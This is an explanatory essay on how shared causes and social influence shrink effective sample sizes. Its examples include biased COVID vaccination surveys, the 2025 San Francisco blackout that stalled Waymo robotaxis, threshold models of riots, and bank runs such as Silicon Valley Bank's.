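During the COVID-19 pandemic, several surveys asked American adults whether they had received a first vaccine dose. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three of these surveys with later official counts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which showed how far off the survey results were.

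| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 percentage points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its 95% intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and far from the truth.

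To explain the errors, Bradley and colleagues used a formula by one of their number, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng. Take a population of N people. Let Y be each person's true answer (1 for vaccinated, 0 for not), and let R be 1 if the survey recorded an answer from that person and 0 otherwise. Write r for the correlation between R and Y across the population, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. If n people respond, then

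survey average − population average = r · √((N − n)/n) · σ

where σ is the standard deviation of Y in the population. This is an identity, true of every unweighted survey without false answers (a version for weighted surveys also exists). Squaring the error and setting it equal to σ²/n_eff, the variance of an ideal random sample, gives

n_eff = n / [(N − n) · r²]

More exactly, the formula uses the expected value of r² over repetitions of the survey. There were about 255 million adults in the United States, so with 250,000 responses the square root in the error formula is about 32. An r of only about 0.01 then produces an error of 17 points. In a simple random sample, r is zero on average, and its typical size is about 1/√N, or 0.00006 here.

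Using Meng's design effect, which covers both bias and extra variance, Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey's weekly sample in April 2021 had an effective size of fewer than ten people. Kish's conventional design effect accounts for the survey's weights but covers only the extra variance. It was about 1.4 to 1.5, which would leave an effective sample of some 170,000. Part of the bias arose because people without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and the Facebook survey had too few of them and did not correct for it. But the Household Pulse corrected for education and race and was still off by 14 points.

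Election surveys have similar defects. According to *Six Statistical Senses* (2022), r for voting for Donald Trump in 2016 was about −0.005, so answers from 2.3 million people would have been no more accurate than an ideal random sample of about 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) applied the method to a 60,000-person survey from 2024 and found an r of −0.003 after adjusting for turnout. The effective sample size was between 12 and 22 in every state, although Texas had 4,222 respondents and Wyoming 88. Those sizes come from unweighted answers and include people who didn't vote, so they understate how accurate a finished poll would be.

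### Two different correlations

The data defect correlation r and the correlation ρ between people both shrink the effective sample size, but either can occur without the other. Suppose the city's residents decide independently whether to call, and a planner who does not know the 1% figure asks them whether they called yesterday. Callers are twice as likely to respond as others, and about 1.98% of the 10,000 people who answer report a call. The correlation r is about 0.01, which makes the 10,000 answers about as accurate as a random sample of 103 people. The planner will expect 19,800 calls a day, but the actual total still averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of 99.5, because the defect in the survey does not affect how people behave.

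Now suppose that residents' choices have ρ = 0.001 and that the planner has a perfect record of everyone's calls yesterday. The error in Meng's formula is zero because the record includes everyone (n = N), but tomorrow's total will still vary with a standard deviation of about 3,150. A negative ρ makes a total steadier, while a negative r biases a survey as much as a positive r of the same size.

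### Effective for which question?

An effective sample size belongs to one quantity, not to a population or a survey as a whole. Under equal correlation, the difference between the shares of callers in the two halves of the city has variance

(1 − ρ)σ² · (2/n + 2/n)

The shared component, which has variance ρσ², affects both halves equally and cancels when we subtract one from the other. A million residents with ρ = 0.001 are therefore worth slightly more than a million independent residents when we compare the halves, but only 999 when we predict the total.

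The Facebook survey shows the same contrast. In *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) found a median effective sample size of 15 for the US vaccination rate and 10,113 for its change from one week to the next. In India the figures were 2 and 1,922. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped run the US survey, made a similar point about ranking states by vaccination rate. A random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank states as well as the survey did in late March 2021, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. They argue that the survey should not be judged by its error in the national average, because it was built to detect trends and local outbreaks.

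This defence works only to the extent that the bias stays constant. Bradley and colleagues point out that the survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also overstated the speed of vaccination. That is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that the median error in the weekly change was 0.7 points. An error of that size is small for one week but would add up to about 10 points over their 14 weeks if it always had the same sign.

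An effective sample size also does not determine the probability of an overload, for the same reason as in the city with rare surges. Suppose that on 9% of days 20,001 randomly selected residents call, and on the other days about 9,000 do. The average is still 10,000 calls, with a standard deviation of about 3,150 and an effective sample size of 999, but the line fails about once every eleven days.

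A planner therefore cannot correct the Chernoff bound by replacing n with the effective sample size. With 999 in place of a million, the formula gives a probability of at most 2% for 20,000 or more calls, but the true probability for this city is higher. Chebyshev's inequality remains valid and gives an upper bound of 9.9%.

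## What does a shared cause do to a large population?

A shared cause, such as a blackout or a heatwave, changes the behaviour of many people at once. As a population grows, its average behaviour still settles near one value, but that value depends on whether there is a blackout. Someone who does not know whether a blackout is coming therefore remains uncertain about the average, however large the population is.

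### The common-shock model

In the common-shock model, the state of the world first sets a calling probability Q for the day, and each resident then independently calls with probability Q. A very hot day that doubles everyone's chance of calling is one state, and the model assigns a probability to each state. The morning lottery is the extreme case, in which Q is either 0 or 1.

Suppose Q is 1% on ordinary days and 30% on one day in 1,000, when something like a major blackout gives much of the city a reason to call. The expected value of Q is 1.029%, so the expected total rises slightly, to 10,290 calls.

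Lenders use the same model for loan defaults. *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022) describes a general version, the Bernoulli mixture model, in which each borrower has their own default probability for each state of the economy. Once the state is known, defaults are independent. Similarly, a blackout could raise the probability of calling to 60% in one district and leave it at 1% in another.

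Two residents are independent for someone who knows the state, but not for someone who doesn't. Given Q, both call with probability Q², so overall both call with probability E[Q²]. Subtracting the product of their separate probabilities gives

Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = E[Q²] − E[Q]² = Var(Q)

In the city, Var(Q) = 0.001 · 0.999 · 0.29², or about 0.000084. Dividing this by the variance of a single choice, 0.0102, gives a correlation of about 0.008 between two residents' choices. Learning that one resident called raises the probability that another did only from 1.03% to 1.85%.

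### The average settles on a random value

In an unlimited population of interchangeable people, the common-shock model describes the only possible kind of dependence. The people's choices are called exchangeable, meaning that reshuffling the people leaves the probability of every pattern of choices unchanged. In 1931 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no choices is a mixture of independent sequences. *Computable de Finetti measures* (2009) compares such a sequence to repeated flips of a coin whose weight is itself random.

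*An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem* (Kirsch, 2018) starts from the powers of the average, X̄. Expanding the k-th power gives nᵏ products, one for each way of picking k people in order with repetition allowed. At most (k − 1)ᵏ · nᵏ⁻¹ of these products include someone more than once, so their share of the total goes to zero as n grows. Because the people are interchangeable, the other products all have the same expected value, which is the probability that k different people all call.

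The expected value of X̄ᵏ therefore converges for every k. For a quantity between 0 and 1, these expected powers determine the whole distribution, so the distribution of the average also converges. Its limit is the distribution of Q, and Q need not be a single number. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) states a stronger version: the average converges with probability one to whichever value of Q occurred. In the city, totals are close to 10,000 on ordinary days and close to 300,000 on shock days, and the expected total of 10,290 would be unusual on either kind of day.

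Nekrasov's claim that the law of large numbers requires independence is true for an infinite exchangeable population. If the population's average converges to a fixed number, Q must be constant, so the choices are independent. Zero correlation between pairs of choices is also enough to make them all independent, because it makes Var(Q) zero.

This conclusion can fail for a finite population. In the city with rare surges to 20,001 calls, the residents' calls were exchangeable and every pair was independent, but the line still failed about once in 28 years. A simpler example is two people, with a fair coin deciding which one calls each day. Their calls have a correlation of −1, which no common-shock model can produce because Var(Q) is never negative. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (2024) studies how closely mixtures of independent choices approximate finite exchangeable sequences.

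### What a larger population cannot remove

For a given Q, the average has expected value Q and variance Q(1 − Q)/n. Its overall variance is the expected value of that variance plus the variance of Q:

Var(X̄) = E[Q(1 − Q)]/n + Var(Q)

The first term comes from individual decisions and shrinks as n grows. The second comes from the shared state and stays at ρσ², the floor that limits the effective sample size to about 121 people in this example. With a million residents, the first term is about 0.00000001 and the second is 0.000084, so the shared state accounts for almost all the variance. The standard deviation of daily calls is about 9,170.

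On an ordinary day the probability of an overload is at most about 10^(−1,700), as before. On a shock day about 300,000 people call a line that can handle 20,000, and an overload is practically certain. The overall probability is therefore one in 1,000, or about once every 2.7 years. Suppose the capacity grows in proportion to the population:

| People | Capacity | Overload probability if Q is always 1% | Overload probability with the shock |
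|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.15% | 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 200 | at most about 10^(−17) | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | at most about 10^(−1,700) | 0.1% |
| 100,000,000 | 2,000,000 | at most about 10^(−170,000) | 0.1% |

Once a town has 10,000 people, adding more does not make it more predictable. Further gains appear only in a calculation that ignores the shared shock.

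Moderate spare capacity doesn't help either. A planner who knows the true standard deviation and sets capacity six standard deviations above the expected total will build a line for about 65,000 calls. The line will still fail on one day in 1,000. To prevent this, the planner needs capacity for slightly more than 300,000 calls, or a way to lower the calling probability on shock days.

### Why a small correlation can hide a large shock

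In all three cities below, people call with an average probability of 1.029% and every pair has a correlation of about 0.008, but the line fails at very different rates:

| How the calling probability varies | Probability of more than 20,000 calls | Typical size of an overload |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11% or 1.95%, equally often | about 0.002% | just over 20,000 calls |
| 1%, but 30% on one day in 1,000 | 0.1% | 300,000 calls |
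| 0.24% on 58% of days, 2.1% on the rest | 42% | 21,000 calls |

*Model Risk in Credit Risk* (2019) studies this problem for 100 equally correlated borrowers. For a fixed default probability and correlation, it derives the lowest and highest possible "value at risk", the loss that a portfolio exceeds with only a given small probability. The gap between the two can be large, especially when defaults are likely.

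Correlation describes only pairs of people, and larger groups provide much more information about the shock. In the city with the 30% day, if one randomly chosen resident called, the probability that another did is 1.85%. If two called, the probability for a third is 15%, and if three called, the probability for a fourth is 29%. The probability rises because each additional caller is further evidence that the day is a shock day.

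Tail dependence measures how often extremes occur together. *Non-linear dependences in finance* (2013) defines it as the probability that one quantity is above a chosen percentile of its distribution, given that the other is above the same percentile of its own. Each quantity is above its 99.9th percentile on one day in 1,000.

The highest 0.1% of daily totals in one half of the city fall on the shock days, which also bring the highest totals in the other half, so tail dependence at the 99.9% level is close to 1. If the two halves' totals instead followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, tail dependence at that level would be only about 0.05. For joint normal distributions with any correlation below 1, it falls to zero as the level approaches 100%.

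On ordinary days, when Q stays at 1%, residents decide independently and the correlation between the halves is zero. Over all days, including shock days, the correlation is 0.9998. A year of records has a 69% chance of containing no shock day, and a planner who had only that record would find no sign of dependence.

In a real city, the calling probability also drifts a little on ordinary days. If it is 0.95% on half of them and 1.05% on the other half, the correlation between two residents' decisions to call is about 0.000025 across those days. The planner could see this drift in the daily totals, because their standard deviation would be about 510 instead of 99.5. But the planner couldn't learn from those totals that a day with a 30% calling probability is possible.

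Financial data present a similar difficulty. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010) argues that linear correlation is a natural measure for normal distributions and a related family, but that risk managers need to look beyond it. In *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences*, Malevergne and Sornette tested whether pairs of assets depend on each other as jointly normal variables do, whatever the distribution of each asset alone. For most pairs of currencies and major stocks, the data were consistent with normal dependence, but also with some alternatives that have tail dependence, and a user of the normal model might miss as many as three in five joint extremes.

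### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo designs its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car may also request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed, and it waits for the answer. During the blackout, many cars running the same software had reason to request confirmation at about the same time.

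In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reports that some traffic signals were dark by noon, but its cars had no notable difficulty at first. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume, replies slowed, and some cars remained stationary at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected a loss of mobile phone coverage, but Waymo later attributed the delays to the backlog of requests.

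A backlog can form suddenly once demand passes capacity. Suppose, with invented figures, that remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute. If 25 arrive each minute, then after half an hour 150 cars are waiting and the newest request will wait seven and a half minutes for a worker. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had about 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Such a ratio can work well when cars need help at different times. Waymo said at the city's hearing in March 2026 that it could add operators as demand rose, but did not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges.

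According to Waymo's filing, its cars stopped 1,593 times between noon and 11 p.m., for at least two minutes each time. Only 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area during those hours, so some must have stopped more than once. The Voice of San Francisco reports the same explanation from a Waymo spokesperson. The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, instead writes in its summary of the hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, and KQED gives a similar figure.

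Waymo says that the count includes stops caused by congestion, other drivers and routine road conditions, as well as those caused by dark traffic signals. In over 96% of cases, the car later continued by itself. The rest required manual retrieval, and the SFCTA counted at least 63 such cases.

The delays still affected emergency services. According to the SFCTA, Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reports that emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

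*Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, GSMinfo's Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that people's calls to 911 also rose, by 40%. In the city of a million independent residents, a rise of that size would be 40 standard deviations above the average.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 stoppages happened at different dark signal crossings, about 5,400 crossings involved no long stop. This is good evidence that the cars could usually handle a dark signal. But the length of the queue depends on how many requests arrive together, which a success rate per crossing does not show.

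Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and it can now mark a region as blacked out to give cars there more context. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that cars with this information don't need to ask for help at dark signals. In the common-shock model, marking a region doesn't change the probability of a blackout, but it lowers the probability that a car asks for help during one. It also makes the cars depend on a shared instruction, so an error in that instruction could affect many of them at once.

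A remedy for blackouts may not help with other shared causes. CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week* describes robotaxis stalled in traffic lanes after the fireworks on 4 July 2026. In November 2026 Waymo paused its San Francisco service again because of flooding, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Axios that the blackout was a preview of what an earthquake would do.

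### How insurers treat shared risks

Insurers cannot remove a shared risk by selling more policies in the same city. Suppose a company pays $100 for every emergency call and charges each of the million residents the expected cost, about $1.03 a day. On an ordinary day it collects enough to cover 290 more calls than it receives. On a shock day it falls short by 289,710 calls, or about $29 million. It gains exactly that much over 999 ordinary days, so the premium is right on average, but the shock may come in the first week, before the company has saved enough to cover it.

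The company therefore needs capital, its own funds, to absorb a loss that comes before premiums have built up. The European Union's Solvency II rules set a main capital requirement intended to cover one year's losses with 99.5% probability. An insurer still has to estimate how bad a shared event could be, and a record of ordinary days helps little with that estimate.

Reinsurance spreads the loss more widely. Another company takes part of the premium and agrees to pay some of the insurer's losses, often those above a threshold. If a reinsurer takes on all the payments for 100 such cities, and their shocks are independent, high payments in some cities tend to be offset by low payments in others, just as they are among residents whose losses are independent. The standard deviation of the reinsurer's total payments is then about 9% of their expected value, compared with 89% for a single city.

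Spreading policies across cities does not protect an insurer if a war or a pandemic reaches all the cities at once. Excluding such events from policies limits the insurer's losses, but policyholders or the state then bear the cost.

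## What happens when people react to one another?

Choices can be correlated even without an outside event such as a blackout, because people react to one another. Someone who calls the emergency line about smoke may tell neighbours, who then call too. Weak reactions make a total vary somewhat more than it would if people chose independently, while strong ones can give the same population two or more possible totals. A planner who knows every resident's habits may then be unable to predict which total will occur.

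Suppose each call prompts an average of g further calls on the same day. If g is below 1, one spontaneous call then leads to an average of 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g) calls, including itself. The expected total stays at 10,000 if there are 10,000(1 − g) spontaneous calls on average. If the number of spontaneous calls and the number that each call prompts both follow Poisson distributions (the standard model for counts of rare events), the standard deviation of the total is 100/(1 − g). The total is the number of calls, so a person who calls twice is counted twice.

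| Further calls prompted by each call (g) | Spontaneous calls | Standard deviation of daily calls | Probability of an overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100 | about 10^(−1,700) |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 200 | about 10^(−330) |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 2 × 10^(−13) |
| 0.95 | 500 | 2,000 | about 0.01% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10,000 | about 11% |

The line is safe in this model unless g is close to 1, but the expected total number of calls is very sensitive to g. If spontaneous calls stay at 1,000 a day and g rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the expected total doubles to 20,000, and the line fails on nearly half of days. Above g = 1, calls can keep multiplying until people run out of neighbours to tell.

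### One person's threshold

This model assumes that everyone reacts in the same way. If people react differently, the total can depend on a single person, as Granovetter (1978) shows in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. He imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must riot before that person joins.

Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, these two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. Now replace the person with threshold 1 by someone with threshold 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. A newspaper would probably describe a crowd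 of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. Granovetter therefore warns against inferring people's dispositions from what a crowd does.

The general rule takes one line. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is at most x, with thresholds now expressed as shares of the crowd, and let r(t) be the share who have joined by step t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

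and the riot stops growing at the first share r for which F(r) = r.

Jumps also occur with less contrived thresholds. Granovetter gives 100 people normally distributed thresholds with an average of 25 and varies only the standard deviation. As the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six. Just beyond that point, the number jumps to nearly 100, because F(r) no longer equals r at any low value of r.

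Away from such a jump, sampling error disappears in a larger crowd. With a standard deviation of 10, almost any large crowd drawn from this population stays below 1% participation, and with 15 almost everyone joins. But sampling error still matters with the uniform thresholds from 0 to 99. Granovetter calculates that if 100 people gather at random from a city with these thresholds, in 51% of cases the riot has at most one participant, and in only about 2.7% do all 100 join.

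A random crowd of a million is no more likely to join in full, if thresholds are whole percentages of the crowd. The probability that everyone joins is about 1%. For that to happen, the share of people with thresholds below each percentage must be at least that percentage. Each of the 100 threshold groups has a small random surplus or deficit compared with the expected 1%, and these add up to zero. If the groups are arranged in a circle in order of threshold, then, barring ties, the running total stays at or above zero from exactly one starting point. Everyone joins only if that starting point is the group with a threshold of zero, and each group is equally likely to be the right one. The law of large numbers still applies to the thresholds, since each group's share is very close to 1%, but a tiny deviation in any group can stop the riot.

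Granovetter's basic model assumes that everyone reacts to the whole crowd. In simulations where friends counted for more than strangers, the most common result for the crowd that had produced 100 rioters was a single rioter. The crowd with the missing threshold rarely produced more than five to ten. So a planner would need to know both the predicted total and how easily small changes can upset it.

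### When an average has more than one solution

In threshold models, each person reacts to others in a fixed way. The economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf added random private tastes, and their model gives the exact strength of influence above which a population's average choice can take any of several values.

Suppose residents choose between two messaging apps and prefer the one that others use. Code the choice of person i as ωᵢ = 1 for the first app and ωᵢ = −1 for the second, and let m be the average choice that people expect. An even split is m = 0. Person i's payoff is

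hωᵢ + Jmωᵢ + a random private taste for that option

The number h is a preference that everyone shares, and J is the strength of social influence. If the difference between a person's two random tastes follows a logistic distribution, whose curve resembles the normal one, that person chooses the first app with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−2β(h + Jm)))

A larger β means that private tastes vary less, so the rest of the payoff matters more. When expectations are correct, the average choice must equal the average that people expected, which gives

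m = tanh(β(h + Jm))

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, with slope 1 at zero. When h = 0, neither app has an advantage, and the right-hand side has slope βJ near m = 0. If βJ is at most 1, the curve meets the line only at m = 0, and the apps split the city evenly. If βJ is above 1, the curve starts steeper than the line and then flattens, so there are three solutions. The middle one, m = 0, is unstable because any small lead for one app grows.

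At βJ = 1.2, the first app ends up with either 17% or 83% of the city. Suppose it starts at 17% and the shared preference h slowly shifts in its favour. Its share rises to about 30% and then jumps to about 87%. At the value of h where it jumps, only 52.8% of people would choose this app without any influence. If h is large enough, there is only one solution even when βJ is above 1.

How much does the total vary before that happens? In Brock and Durlauf's basic model people react to an *expected* average, and given that expectation they choose independently. Fluctuations grow when people react to the actual average. Suppose one randomly chosen resident at a time reconsiders after seeing the current split, and let D be the number of people using the first app minus half the population. Dropping that resident's old choice reduces D by D/n on average, and the new choice adds back about βJ · D/n.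 On average, then, D moves towards zero by (1 − βJ)D/n at each step, while randomness in the choice adds a variance of about 1/2. The two effects balance when

Var(D) = n / [4(1 − βJ)]

Without influence, this is the familiar n/4. With influence, the effective sample size is n(1 − βJ):

| βJ, in a city of a million | Standard deviation of the number of users | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
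| 0 | 500 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 707 | 500,000 |
| 0.9 | 1,580 | 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | about 17,100 | about 850 |

The formula fails at exactly 1, where the pull towards an even split nearly vanishes, so the last row comes from a more exact calculation. In that case, the variance of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n.

Growing fluctuations can therefore serve as a warning while βJ is approaching 1, but not when it is well above 1. At βJ = 1.2, a city of a million people in which 17% use the first app stays near 17%, with a standard deviation of only about 665 users, and chance alone would effectively never move it to 83%. A planner with decades of records would see a steady share. But 83% is just as stable, and a campaign or a temporary outage of the other app could move the city there permanently.

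### The same songs in eight worlds

A population normally makes a choice only once, so nobody can observe what else it might have chosen. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got round this by having several groups choose from the same songs at the same time. Over two experiments, 14,341 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,400 visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. Each of the other visitors entered one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people, where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

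All the worlds began with zero downloads and had similar visitors. If tastes alone determined success, a song's share of downloads would have differed between worlds only because of sampling error.

Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability as the difference in a song's market share between two worlds, averaged over all songs and pairs of worlds. For comparison, they randomly split the independent group in half 1,000 times and calculated the same measure for the halves. In both experiments, the influenced worlds differed from one another significantly more than the independent halves did. The most appealing songs, judged by their popularity in the independent group, never did very badly, and the least appealing never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

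Influence also made success more unequal, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 if one song has the entire share. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and the Gini coefficients of the eight worlds ranged from 0.28 to 0.42. In the second, a single list ranked the songs by downloads, and the coefficients ranged from 0.45 to 0.56, compared with 0.19 for the independent group (Salganik and Watts, 2009, *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*). Unpredictability was about 50% higher in the second experiment than in the first, though the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The increase may not be due to imitation alone, since people also tend to click on the top item in a list.

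Other statistics stayed fairly stable. In the first experiment, people downloaded 1.2 songs each in the influenced worlds and 1.1 in the independent group. In the second, the figures were 1.4 and 1.5. A forecaster could have predicted total downloads from the independent group while being badly wrong about which songs would get them. A song's average rank over eight worlds was also predictable, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two experiments. But a record company sells in only one world, where a song's rank can differ from that average.

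Most visitors were young Americans, but Salganik and Watts repeated the second design with 2,930 older and more international participants and again found that influence increased both inequality and unpredictability. The individual hits changed, though. An acoustic ballad that had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds came fifth in one of the two new worlds and sixth in the other.

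### Does influence make a crowd less accurate?

Unlike song rankings, factual estimates can be checked against a correct answer. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 people factual questions and let some of them revise their answers after seeing either the average of other people's answers or all the individual ones. The answers became more alike, but their collective error did not shrink. The truth also tended to end up closer to the edge of the range of answers, and people became more confident without becoming more accurate.

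For example, three planners estimate tomorrow's calls at 10,000, 14,000 and 18,000, and the correct number is 10,000. If each then moves halfway towards the average of 14,000, their estimates become 12,000, 14,000 and 16,000. The average is still 4,000 too high, and the range no longer contains the correct number. An outsider who takes the closer agreement as a sign of accuracy will be misled, much as with the closely matching election polls of 2024.

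Influence can also help. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reported in 2017 that group averages became more accurate in decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of contacts. People whose first estimates were better tended to revise them less. If the planner who said 10,000 keeps that estimate and the other two move halfway to the average, the estimates become 10,000, 14,000 and 16,000, and their average improves to about 13,300. In centralised networks, the average moved towards the estimate of the person at the centre, whether or not that person was right.

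The two findings are compatible. When everyone has equal influence and moves by the same fraction, the average does not change, so any gain or loss depends on who defers to whom. Either way, the final answers are no longer independent, and the number of people who agree is a poor guide to how much evidence they have between them.

### A bank run as a second equilibrium

Banks depend on total withdrawals staying stable. They promise depositors their money at any time, but invest most of it in loans that take years to repay. This works if only a few depositors need cash at once. In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published a model in which this arrangement also makes a run possible, even when the bank's loans are sound.

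Suppose a million people each deposit $100 in a bank. Each has an independent 1% chance of needing the money early, and only the depositor knows whether they do. The bank's loans return $120 for every $100 if held to the end, but only $100 if the bank ends them early. The bank promises $110 to anyone who withdraws early and divides whatever is left among those who wait.

If only people with a real need withdraw, about 10,000 do so, with a standard deviation of 99.5. The bank ends $1.1 million of loans to pay them. The remaining $98.9 million grows to about $118.7 million, or $119.88 for each person who waited. This is more than the $110 paid for withdrawing, so people without an urgent need do better by waiting, and if they wait, the bank's forecast is correct.

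Now suppose everyone expects everyone else to withdraw. The bank can raise only $100 million, enough to pay $110 to about 909,000 people, and the rest get nothing. A depositor who waits will certainly get nothing, so it is better to join the queue. The run is also an equilibrium, because nobody gains by acting differently given what the others do.

The tipping point in this example is 45% of depositors. If f is the share who withdraw, those who wait get 120 · (1 − 1.1f)/(1 − f) dollars each, which falls below $110 once f exceeds 0.4545. If each depositor withdrew independently with a probability of 1%, the probability of reaching that level would be at most about 10^(−612,000) by the Chernoff bound. But depositors who expect a run do not withdraw with a fixed probability of 1%, so this bound does not measure the risk of a run. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists bank runs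 among the applications of models in which people act once enough others do.

The model doesn't explain what makes depositors switch from one expectation to the other. Real runs often involve bad news about the bank, which can make it hard to separate panic from a sensible response to losses.

In the letter introducing its official review, the Federal Reserve (2023) calls the failure of Silicon Valley Bank a textbook case of mismanagement and describes a highly concentrated business that relied heavily on uninsured deposits. Interest rates were rising and technology firms, the bank's main customers, were struggling when it announced on 8 March 2023 that it was selling securities and intended to raise capital. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and management expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March.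 California's regulator closed the bank that day. The actual and expected withdrawals together equalled about two-thirds of the bank's total assets at the end of 2021.

Silicon Valley Bank's depositors made fewer independent decisions than the number of accounts would suggest. Many were technology firms with the same venture capital investors, and the Fed's review found that these investors and firms withdrew in a coordinated way, spurred on by social media. PBS's *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank executives, itself in bank failure* reports that, according to the review, this run took hours, while those of 2008 took days.

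Depositors have no reason to withdraw merely because others might if the state will repay them in full whatever happens to the bank. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, deposit insurance for everyone removes the run equilibrium, and the insurer never has to pay for a pure panic if people believe its promise. In the United States, however, the standard limit was $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and many of Silicon Valley Bank's business customers held far more. Two days after the bank's closure, the government announced that it would protect all its depositors, including those above the limit.

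Deposit insurance does not remove losses on the bank's investments. According to beSpacific's summary of a later review by the Fed's inspector general, this failure cost the Deposit Insurance Fund an estimated $16.1 billion. Insured depositors also have less reason to care how a bank invests, so more depends on its supervisors. The Fed's review concluded that Fed supervisors had been too slow to act.

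### When people avoid what others choose

People sometimes avoid what they expect others to choose. A driver avoids a crowded bridge, and someone with a minor question hangs up on hearing that the wait is an hour. *Aggregate Efficiency in Games* (Mudekereza, 2025) compares this case with imitation, using vaccination as an example. The more people are vaccinated, the less another person gains from it, so the share of people who want a vaccine falls as the share they expect to be vaccinated rises. In equilibrium the two shares are equal, which can happen at only one point if one falls as the other rises. With imitation they rise together, so there may be several equilibria.

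When people avoid what others choose, the total can also be steadier than if they chose independently. Suppose a million drivers choose between two bridges, and one driver at a time reconsiders after seeing the current traffic. The formula for Var(D) still holds, but J is now negative. At βJ = −1, the variance is half what it would be under independence, so the share of drivers on either bridge is as steady as it would be with two million independent drivers. The standard deviation of the number on either bridge falls from 500 to about 354. The average correlation between two drivers is only about −1 in two million, far too small to notice in any one pair.

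The extreme case is a fixed limit. If a clinic has 10,000 doses a day and more than 10,000 people always want one, exactly 10,000 people get a dose, however unpredictable each person's visit is. Each person who gets a dose takes it from someone else, and in a population of n people, the correlation between any two people's outcomes is −1/(n − 1), the lowest value that all pairs can share.

People also need reasonably good information about what others are doing. In Mudekereza's model, they estimate this from samples, such as their neighbours or news feeds, and may wrongly treat these observations as independent. He proves that with large samples this mistake leaves the population average unchanged under almost all possible patterns of correlation. "Almost all" is a mathematical term and does not mean that the exceptions are rare in practice. He argues that platforms and social networks can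 produce these exceptions, sometimes because a company profits from them. For example, a viral campaign might keep vaccination too low no matter how much people read.

Timing matters as well. Suppose the drivers see only yesterday's traffic and all choose at once this morning. Given yesterday's figures, their choices are independent, which adds the usual variance of n/4. They also overcorrect for yesterday's imbalance, and carry βJ times that imbalance into today. The long-run variance is

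Var(D) = n / [4(1 − (βJ)²)]

The spread is larger than under independence whether people imitate or avoid one another. At βJ = −0.5, the standard deviation is 577 drivers, compared with 408 if drivers chose one at a time and could see live traffic. When βJ is below −1, the even split becomes unstable. At βJ = −1.5, about 93% of drivers take the same bridge each day, and the crowded bridge alternates from one day to the next.

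## What if a few members account for most of the total?

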